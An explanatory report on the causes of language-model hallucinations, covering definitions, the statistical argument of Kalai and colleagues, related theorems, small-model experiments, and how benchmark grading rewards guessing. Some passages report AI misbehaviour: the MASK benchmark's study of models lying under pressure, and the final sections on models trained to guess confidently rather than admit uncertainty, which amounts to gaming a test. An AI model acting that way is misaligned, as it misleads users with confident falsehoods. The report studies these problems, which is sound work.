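# Why language models produce false statements: the general cause and the single failing prompt

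## What a false statement by a language model is, and two questions about it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they sometimes give false answers that sound as fluent and confident as true ones. Researchers call these errors hallucinations.

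In an invented example, a user types "Who composed the opera Fidelio?" and the model correctly answers "Beethoven". Another user asks the same model for the same fact in the style of a form, "Opera: Fidelio. Composer:", and the model answers "Mozart". Only the format of the prompt, the text that the user supplies, has changed. A near-identical pair is two prompts that differ slightly in wording, format or one detail, one of which the model answers correctly and the other falsely.

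This case raises two questions. The general question is why language models produce hallucinations at all, and at roughly what rate. The single-case question is why this model answered "Mozart" to the form when it answered "Beethoven" to the question. A good answer to the general question may leave the single-case question open.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. This definition follows *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three plausible dates with no warning that they might be wrong: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

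The words "presents as fact" exclude a reply such as "I am not sure, but maybe Mozart", which gives the reader a reason to check. Not all researchers exclude such replies. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported doing so in their own work. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things.

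Lying requires more than a false statement. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. They take a model's "belief" to be the answer it consistently gives to neutral questions. They then apply pressure, for instance by asking for a press statement that would read better with a false figure, and check whether the answer changes. In the Fidelio pair, the model also changed its answer, but both prompts are neutral, and a form about an opera offers no incentive to mislead anyone. Ren and colleagues would therefore record an inconsistency, and so no belief for the model to contradict.

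A model may also repeat an error from its training text. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for false statements that are likely given the training text. If thousands of web pages repeat a myth about the human brain, a model that repeats the myth has reproduced its training text accurately. Such an answer can fit the wording of the definition above, but its cause is easy to state. Falsehoods that did not come from the training text are harder to explain, and Kalai and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that these would occur even if that text contained no errors.

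Contradicting a supplied document is a different failure. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the input. A summary that changes a date from the source is unfaithful even if the new date is correct. This report is about factuality hallucinations. Fiction written on request, such as a story about Mozart writing Fidelio, also falls outside the definition because nobody has presented it as fact.

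Some authors prefer "confabulation", a psychiatric term for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and that a language model has no sensory experience. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that "confabulation" is more considerate of people with mental illness, and that healthy people also confabulate when they reconstruct a memory. However, fewer readers know the term.

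"Confabulation" has also acquired narrower meanings that conflict. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) reserve it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Kim and colleagues reserve it for nearly the opposite, an error that persists under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting they try. If any of those changes brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The false half of a near-identical pair is a semantic illusion. With ten rewordings per question, semantic illusions made up 62% of the wrong answers from two mid-sized open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and confabulations made up 36%. However, one success among many attempts is enough for an error to count as a semantic illusion, and the median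 question in that group was answered correctly under only 13% to 17% of its rewordings.

### How a model produces an answer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then turns each token into a list of numbers. A small model described in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and represents each one with 768 numbers.

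These lists pass through a stack of two kinds of layers. Attention layers bring information from earlier tokens into each token's list. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example of "bank", which suggests a financial institution on its own but a riverside when it appears near "water" and "mud". Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token's list separately.

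Neither kind of layer replaces the list it receives. Each reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running state the residual stream: the sum of the token's original list and the outputs of all the layers so far. In symbols, the state after layer pair $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

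where $a_\ell$ is the attention layer's addition and $m_\ell$ the MLP layer's. What one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular prompt. Its parameters are the billions of numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model answers. The model uses the same parameters for both Fidelio prompts. Apart from the element of chance described below, the difference between "Beethoven" and "Mozart" must therefore come from how those parameters turn two slightly different strings of tokens into different activations.

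After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}.$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose there are only three candidate names for the composer of Fidelio, and each is a single token. The logits below are invented.

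| Next token | Logit after the question | Probability | Logit after the form | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beethoven | 6.0 | 69% | 5.0 | 35% |
| Mozart | 5.0 | 25% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Weber | 3.5 | 6% | 3.5 | 8% |

For the question, the three exponentials are about 403, 148 and 33. They add up to 585, and 403 divided by 585 gives Beethoven's 69%. In the form, Beethoven's logit is one point lower and Mozart's is half a point higher, which reverses their order.

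The model then samples, which means it draws one token at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one. Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "Beethoven" after the question rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 53%. Many experiments remove chance by always taking the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

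If a model answers one of two near-identical prompts correctly and the other incorrectly, the difference might be due to chance. At a temperature of 1, the model in the table would answer "Mozart" to the plain question a quarter of the time. Farquhar and colleagues report that a model given identical instructions and asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. To show that a change of wording caused the difference, an experimenter has to use greedy decoding or sample each prompt many times.

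### Training, and what researchers mean by a feature

The parameters get most of their content from pretraining. The developer has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text has no labels showing which statements are true. Pretraining produces a base model, which treats an instruction as text to complete, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. Given "Name three operas", it may well continue with more exam questions.

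Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to follow instructions from worked examples. Developers may then use people's rankings of different answers, either to train a second model that scores outputs (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or to adjust the parameters directly (direct preference optimization). Some add reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The open model OLMo 2 7B went through fine-tuning, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses the copies that the model's developers released after each stage, which let researchers see where in the sequence a behaviour changes.

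Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining for Olmo 3 7B and 45 billion of post-training, less than one per cent as much. So a model probably acquires most of its facts about opera in pretraining, while post-training strongly influences how it answers questions about them.

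To study what happens inside a trained model, researchers look for features, which are patterns of activations that they can link to a recognisable concept. Beckmann and Queloz explain the usual hypothesis that a feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, and that the further a layer's activations reach in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Their main example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. Researchers found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and that reached its highest values only for that bridge. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that the feature affected the model's output and did not merely accompany the concept.

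Models appear to hold more features than they have neurons, the individual units of a layer, so the features overlap. Researchers commonly try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. They disagree about whether this recovers the features the model uses, and two recent papers support analyzing neurons instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in the MLP layers describe a model's computation as sparsely as the learned features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The unit of analysis is therefore partly the researcher's choice, and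 two sound accounts of the same false answer could use different units.

### Why each question matters

Farquhar and colleagues list invented legal precedents, untrue statements in news articles and risks to life in radiology among the harms of unreliable answers. Anyone who wants models to make fewer false statements needs an answer to the general question, because that answer identifies what raises or lowers the error rate. OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly but only 26% wrongly, because it declined to give a specific answer to 52% of the questions. The error rate fell by almost two thirds, while the share of correct answers hardly changed.

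Figures like these are of little use to a lawyer who has to tell a court how a fictitious precedent got into a filing, or to a hospital reviewing one wrong answer about a drug. Both need an answer to the single-case question. So does an engineer who has to fix the fault, because the right fix depends on the cause. If the model lacks a fact, the engineer has to supply it, but if the model produces the fact under another wording, a different prompt may be enough. Kim and colleagues found that seven methods that rely on estimates of a model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the errors they flagged when some rewording could bring out the right answer, and about 4% when none could.

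By rewording a prompt, an engineer can learn that the model is able to produce the fact, but not why one format failed to elicit it. In *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023), Anthropic explained that researchers know the exact arithmetic of a trained network but not why it produces the behaviour they see, which makes failures hard to diagnose and fix. Someone with full access to the model could record every activation computed before the model outputs "Mozart" and still not know which ones caused that answer.

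## Why a model trained only on true text would still make errors

Explaining why language models in general produce false statements does not require looking inside one. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would still generate false statements even if every statement in its training text were true. Real training text contains plenty of errors, which they expect to make false statements more frequent.

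The proof has to deal with the fact that some models never err. A program that always outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that only recites documents from an error-free training set. But neither program reproduces the overall distribution of text, which is the aim of pretraining. The argument therefore has four steps:

1. Generating valid text is at least as hard as judging validity, because anyone who has a text generator can turn it into a judge.
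2. No learner can make some of these judgements, because nothing in the training text bears on them.
3. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, the match between the probabilities it assigns and how often it is right.
4. A calibrated base model that cannot judge validity must therefore generate errors.

Kalai and Vempala (2024) had already proved a narrower result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It covered only facts that follow no pattern, and it left out prompts and abstentions (answers such as "I don't know"). The 2025 paper added both. A revised version of that paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* with the same main theorem.

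### The Is-It-Valid problem

The Is-It-Valid problem is to label each statement on a long list, such as a list of people's birthdays, as valid or as an error. Each statement is equally likely to be a valid one drawn from the source of the training text or a false one picked at random from all the possible false statements, each with the same chance. Labelling the statements blindly gets about half of them wrong.

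A language model can be used to tell valid statements from errors because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement is labeled valid if its probability is above 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and an error otherwise. For one person's birthday, that threshold is 1/364, because 364 of the 365 dates are wrong.

The main theorem connects the mistakes of this judge with the false statements that the same model generates. If the training distribution contains no errors, then for any base model

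$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{\max_c |\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c |\mathcal{E}_c|} \;-\; \delta .$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model responds with an error to a prompt drawn at random.
- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of the list that the model labels wrongly when it serves as the judge.
- $|\mathcal{V}_c|$ is the number of valid responses to the prompt $c$, and $\max_c$ takes the prompt with the most.
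- $|\mathcal{E}_c|$ is the number of plausible but false responses to $c$, and $\min_c$ takes the prompt with the fewest. The threshold is $1/\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|$.
- $\delta$ is the difference between how often the model's own responses lie above the threshold and how often responses from the training distribution do.

A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 possible errors, so the ratio of valid responses to errors is 2/364, or about 0.005. A true-or-false question has only one possible error, so the ratio is at least 1 and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for such cases.

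A hypothetical model shows how tight the inequality can be. Suppose the model has no information about anyone's birthday, never abstains and gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge labels every statement an error and is wrong about all the valid ones, which are half of the list. With abstention left out, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

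The factor of 2 comes from how the list mixes valid statements and errors. Some of the judge's mistakes are false responses that the model generates with a probability above the threshold of $1/K$, where $K$ is the smallest number of errors that any prompt has. Each of these responses makes up at most $1/(2K)$ of the list entries for its prompt, so they add at least twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$ as to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$.

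The judge's remaining mistakes are valid responses that fall below the threshold. Suppose these make up 30% of the training distribution. They then make up 15% of the list, since only half of the list is valid statements. If $\delta$ is zero, the model must also generate below-threshold responses 30% of the time. Valid responses can account for only a little of that 30%, because each prompt has few of them and each has a probability of at most $1/K$. Nearly all of the 30% must be errors, so the error rate is again about twice the judge's rate of mistakes.

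The theorem uses the model's own probabilities to judge each item on the list, so a separate fact-checker that labelled the whole list correctly would not lower the bound for a model that lacked the same knowledge. The theorem is useful because statisticians have studied for decades why classifiers make mistakes, and each cause they have identified is also a cause of false statements.

### Why pretraining produces calibration

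The inequality is informative only if $\delta$ is small. A small $\delta$ requires much less than full calibration, because $\delta$ compares the model with the training text at only one threshold. A weather forecaster is fully calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance, and likewise for every other percentage. A model that gave every text the same probability would have a $\delta$ of zero despite having learned nothing about language.

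Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining should bring $\delta$ close to zero. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over the training text, where $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability the model gives to text $x$. Suppose that 70% of the model's own responses lie above the threshold, against 60% of the training text, so that $\delta$, the difference between the two shares, is 0.10. Multiplying the probabilities of all responses above the threshold by a number slightly below 1, and raising the others to compensate, would then lower the loss. The slope of the loss under this adjustment has size $\delta$. When training has settled at a minimum, the slope is zero, so $\delta$ is zero too. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

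Some direct evidence for calibration in base models comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. These tests measured a related form of calibration, on the letters A to D, not $\delta$ itself. In principle, anyone with samples of the training text and of the model's output could estimate $\delta$ by counting how many of each lie above the threshold.

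Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, whatever the architecture. Their proof does not depend on next-word prediction. They argue against blaming hallucinations on a model starting a phrase such as "Adam Kalai was born on" and then having to finish it, because any probability distribution over whole texts is also a distribution over next words, and human speakers produce one word at a time too. Their 2026 version emphasizes "next-word pretraining" more, but its proof still uses only the probabilities of complete responses.

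### Facts that follow no pattern

The inequality doesn't determine how large $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is, but Kalai and colleagues can calculate it for one kind of fact. They imagine a set of prompts, such as "When is this person's birthday?", each with a fixed list of possible answers. The correct answer to each prompt is drawn at random from its list, with equal probability for each option and independently of the other prompts. In the training text, the prompts are sometimes followed by the correct answer and sometimes by "I don't know". Because the answers are independent, seeing a million people's birthdays doesn't help a learner predict the next person's.

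The result uses the singleton rate, written $\mathrm{sr}$: the share of training examples that state a fact found only once in the training data. Examples that say "I don't know" do not count as statements of a fact. With $N$ training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%, any learning method produces a model for which

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} .$$

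Here $K$ is again the smallest number of errors that any prompt has. The term with $\sqrt{N}$ accounts for chance in which examples the training data include. If the singleton rate is 0.20, each person has 364 wrong dates and $N$ is 10 million, the term with $K$ is 2/364, or 0.005. The natural logarithm of 10 million is 16.1, so the sampling term is (35 + 96.7)/3,162, or 0.042. The lower bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.042 − δ, which is about 0.153 − δ.

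Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate stays close to the singleton rate. It memorises every answer in the training data. For a person who does not appear in that data, it abstains as often as abstentions occur in the training text, and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate is at most $\mathrm{sr} - \mathrm{sr}/(\max_c|\mathcal{E}_c|+1) + 13/\sqrt{N}$. The table gives both limits for a singleton rate of 0.20.

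| Training examples | Sampling term in the lower bound | Lower bound for any model | Upper limit for the memorising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | none (the formula is negative) | 0.329 |
| 10 million | 0.042 | 0.153 − δ | 0.204 |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.189 − δ | 0.200 |

With 10,000 examples, the formula gives a lower limit of −0.708 − δ, which is uninformative because an error rate can't be negative. With a billion examples, the two limits are nearly equal. Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. This summary is accurate for large training sets and calibrated models.

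### Why facts seen once matter

The theorem predicts errors on facts that never appeared in the training data, not on facts that appeared once. The memorising model gets all the facts that appeared once right, and the theorem uses them only to estimate how often unseen facts will come up.

The estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. A small training set might contain ten mentions of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one for each of two local councillors. If we remove any one mention, the other nine still include the same birthday unless it belongs to a councillor. Two of the ten mentions are therefore new relative to the rest, which suggests that about 20% of further mentions would concern people who are not in the set. Statisticians call this unseen share the missing mass.

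Kalai and colleagues use the independence of the facts to get from the missing mass to an error rate. The birthday of a person who is not in the training data cannot have influenced training, so we can treat it as if it were drawn at random after training, when the judge's labels for all 365 dates are already fixed. Whatever those labels are, the judge is expected to be wrong about that person half the time, as it would be if it labelled blindly. Doubling one half gives 1, so the expected error rate is about as large as the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

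The 2026 version includes examples that show where the theorem applies. Training text repeats the capitals of countries many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero. The theorem's lower bound on errors is then also close to zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong. For many people, however, birthdays and dates of death appear only in one obituary, so the singleton rate for these facts is higher. Training text presumably repeats the composer of Fidelio often too, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the answer "Mozart".

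References to books and articles fit the theory less well. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and others cite them, so Kalai and colleagues would expect a low singleton rate. Yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. This is consistent with the theory, which sets only a lower bound on the error rate, but it means that a low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy. Kalai and colleagues' explanation is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

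### Errors that more facts would not remove

A model may fail because it cannot represent the pattern at all. For a family of models, Kalai and colleagues define $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G})$ as the lowest Is-It-Valid error that any member of the family can reach with any threshold. If each prompt has exactly one valid response and at least $C$ options, then

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal{G}).$$

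This bound holds without any assumption about calibration. It applies to trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from the previous two. For example, the prompt "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same prompt with "He" should end with "his mind". A trigram model predicts the next word only from "out of", so it must give each possible next word the same probability in both cases. There are two options and the best possible judge is right half the time, so the error rate is at least 2 × ½ × ½, or one half, however much text the model is trained on.

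Kalai and colleagues give letter counting as a modern counterpart. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and each time it answered 2 or 3. Other models gave answers as high as 7, though the correct answer is 1. The task is awkward for models because they receive tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Assuming the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues conclude that V3 failed because it was a poor model for the task, not because it lacked information.

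Some problems are too hard to compute. Suppose the training text contains many encrypted messages, each with its correct decryption, but not the secret key. If the encryption is secure, no efficient method can tell a correct decryption of a new message from a random one, even though every training example is true. Let $\beta$ measure how much better than guessing a classifier labels decryptions as correct or random, from 0 for no improvement to 1 for perfect labelling. If there are $M$ possible messages and the model, used as a classifier, does not reach a given $\beta$, its error rate is at least $1 - \beta - 2/(M-1) - \delta$. With a million messages and a $\beta$ of 0.01, this is about $0.99 - \delta$. The model could validly abstain here too, but a calibrated model will rarely do so if the training text always gives an answer.

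Kalai and colleagues discuss two further causes without proving new theorems. Users may send prompts unlike anything in the training text, such as the trick question whether a pound of feathers is lighter than a pound of lead. The training text may also be false, which leads to the imitative falsehoods that *TruthfulQA* tests for. Kalai and colleagues leave this second cause out of the mathematics because they consider its effect self-evident.

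### How realistic the premises are

Real facts are rarely independent and random. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three false titles, all suited to his field of machine learning. GPT-4o also named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, but gave the wrong year. Such answers draw on patterns that connect a person's field, career and publications. Where patterns help, a model will get some unseen facts right, and the singleton theorem will overestimate its errors. The main inequality still holds, but using it then requires measuring $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ instead of counting singletons.

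The theorem also assumes that each fact can be stated in only one way, which is reasonable for dates in a fixed format but for little else. Kalai and colleagues expect that allowing several phrasings would lead to more hallucinations, but they do not prove it. The assumption also makes the singleton rate hard to measure. If three web pages state a birthday in three different ways, a researcher could count them as one fact that appears three times or as three statements that each appear once. Because of this assumption, the theorem also cannot describe how a model's answers to two wordings of the same question are related.

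Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training text contains no errors and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the training examples. They say both simplifications favor the model, but they call the second unrealistic and expect higher error rates without it. Their analysis counts each response as either valid or an error, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is false throughout.

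The premise about calibration has attracted the most theoretical work, because a badly calibrated model might avoid errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine this possibility in the original 2024 setting, which has no prompts. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it outputs a statement absent from its training data. They assume that true statements are rare and that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, if a model's innovation rate is 10%, most of that 10% of its outputs will be false.

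Das and Srivastava prove that a calibrated model with enough missing mass must innovate, meaning it must make statements absent from its training data, and that any model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate. Conversely, a model that only repeats true training statements cannot state a falsehood. Because the link between innovation and hallucination does not depend on calibration, poor calibration alone does not prevent hallucination. They also show that more training data cannot eliminate hallucination while the model continues to innovate. One of the 2024 bounds had left this open because it weakened as the training set grew. Das and Srivastava cite 2025 work by Wu and colleagues that also derives hallucination without assuming calibration.

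The argument depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is close to assuming that facts are random and independent, and it excludes a model that reaches new true statements by reasoning. For example, a program that outputs "3 + 8 = 11" without having read that sum has produced a new true statement.

### The trade-off between breadth and validity

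A model that only repeats its training text is accurate but of little use. Other theorists have asked how much variety a model must give up to avoid invalid output. According to Das and Srivastava, Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked in 2024 whether a learner that sees only valid strings from an unknown language, and gets no feedback on errors, can eventually produce new strings that are all valid. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can, although theorists had known since 1967 that such a learner cannot in general identify the language.

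A learner can avoid invalid output by producing new strings from only a safe part of the language. Kalai and colleagues describe the work of Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and that of Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), as formalising a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and producing the full range of valid output. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either generate some invalid strings or leave out some valid ones, which is called mode collapse.

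The results on breadth and calibration support each other. A calibrated model cannot avoid errors by producing only a narrow range of safe text, because it must give rarer kinds of text about as much probability as the training distribution does. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards breadth, which leads to errors where the training text does not determine what is true.

### Tests on small models

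Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination by building training sets with a known singleton rate. Their simplest models were bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each training example listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year from the film database IMDb. A generated list counted as a hallucination if it was not among the true ones. They drew 10,000 examples for each model and varied the singleton rate by changing how unevenly the facts repeated.

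As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The direction agrees with the theory, but the slope is half of what one would expect from the simplified claim that the hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate. The result is still consistent with the full bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. They caution against using the bound to predict exact rates, since the relationship varied considerably with the type of model and the data. Some of a bigram model's errors come from its simplicity rather than from missing facts, because it can join parts of two true records that share an item.

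They then deliberately raised miscalibration while holding the singleton rate fixed. In the bigram models, they gave extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. The extra weight makes the model favour facts it has learned well, so it less often produces combinations that were not in its training data.

To test transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots, Miao and Kearns generated 10,000 artificial biographies with seven attributes each, such as birth date, home town and employer. They fine-tuned two T5 models and two GPT-2 models on samples with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on samples with lower singleton rates again tended to hallucinate less. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in the training of the smallest T5 model, with a singleton rate of 27.65%, hallucinations fell by roughly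 40%. The model's accuracy when completing prompts stayed about the same, whereas without the repetition it would have kept improving slowly.

In GPT-2, repeating facts late in training increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8% to 10%. Raising miscalibration lowers the theoretical minimum error rate, but a model's actual error rate may not fall with it. Miao and Kearns suggest that miscalibration helps when it concentrates probability on well-learned facts, but they warn that a model may also bring up the repeated facts where they do not belong.

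Of the work discussed here, these experiments test the theory most closely. They support the direction of its predicted effects more strongly than the size. The models are small, and the facts are artificial or highly structured. The transformers learned the facts in fine-tuning, whereas the theorem concerns pretraining. Kalai and Vempala, whose theorem the experiments test, reviewed the work for the journal.

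### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a stronger claim, that no language model of any kind can avoid hallucination. The proof uses diagonalization. It lists all the models in a family as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$ and all possible inputs as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$. It then defines the correct answer to $s_0$ as something other than what $h_0$ outputs, the answer to $s_1$ as something other than what $h_1$ outputs, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong about at least one input.

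If the correct answer to $s_i$ is instead defined as something that none of the models from $h_0$ to $h_i$ outputs, then each model $h_k$ is wrong about $s_k$ and every later input, and so fails on infinitely many inputs. The proof holds for any architecture, training method and amount of data, and it does not require the model to be calibrated. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and draws the same general conclusion.

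The proof is general, but it defines truth so as to contradict the models, and it does not show that the questions people ask have answers of that kind. It also gives no error rate, and the infinitely many inputs that cause errors may together be so rare that no user ever types one. The title of another paper, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), expresses the view that errors can be both unavoidable and extremely rare.

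The dispute with Kalai and colleagues is mainly about abstention. Xu and colleagues assume that each input has exactly one correct output and count every other output as a hallucination. If the correct output is "Beethoven", then "I don't know" is a hallucination too. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) similarly treats silence or refusal as a failure to complete the paradoxical request "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating."

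Kalai and colleagues describe a simple machine that answers questions stored in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8. It replies "I don't know" to everything else. The machine never states a falsehood, so hallucination is not inevitable for language models in general. Their theorem still applies to this machine, which avoids errors because it is badly calibrated and says "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in ordinary text. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, where training pushes the calibration error $\delta$ towards zero.

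Both sides agree that no model can answer every question correctly. Kalai and colleagues write that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer anyone could find. But they don't count an abstention as a hallucination, because it states no falsehood. Under that definition, the diagonalization proof shows only that every model will fail to give some correct answers, a weaker conclusion than the title of Xu and colleagues' paper suggests.

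The database and calculator would make a poor assistant, and nobody has shown how to remove all of a modern chatbot's false statements while keeping its breadth. The theorems do not rule out doing so, because developers can still abandon the calibration that pretraining produces. The 2026 version states that models should be poorly calibrated in this sense after post-training. In a December 2025 talk, Vempala, a co-author, said that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero, but that current tests encourage guessing because they penalise "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

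## Why later training does not remove the errors

Developers can change a model's behaviour after pretraining, so the statistical pressure towards errors in a base model does not explain why finished chatbots still make them. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training on people's rankings reduces hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They attribute the remaining errors to the tests developers use to compare models, most of which give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

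### Why guessing gets the higher score

Binary grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. Suppose a test asks who composed a little-known opera, and the model's best candidate has a 30% chance of being right. The expected score is 0.3 for answering and 0 for abstaining. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses earns about 30 points and makes about 70 false statements, while a model that always abstains earns no points and makes no false statements.

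Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Each question has at least one response that the grader would mark correct, and the number of possible responses is finite, so at least one response must have some chance of being right. Its expected score is therefore above zero, which is the score for abstaining. For example, a blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still has the higher expected score whenever the search finds no clear answer.

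The proof shows which behaviour maximises a score, but not that training produces that behaviour. To connect the two, Kalai and colleagues point out that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms partly by test scores, but do not measure how strong this influence is. The link is more direct in reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, because the grade is the training signal. If the program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, training favours guessing because a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a related symptom in which models invent a missing condition to complete an answer. Song and colleagues named this the "hallucination tax" in 2025.

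### How ten benchmarks treat "I don't know"

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used in four well-known leaderboards. Nine graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. Two of these, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, are multiple-choice exams without an "I don't know" option. Another, SWE-bench, tests software repairs and gives a faulty repair the same score as an admission of uncertainty.

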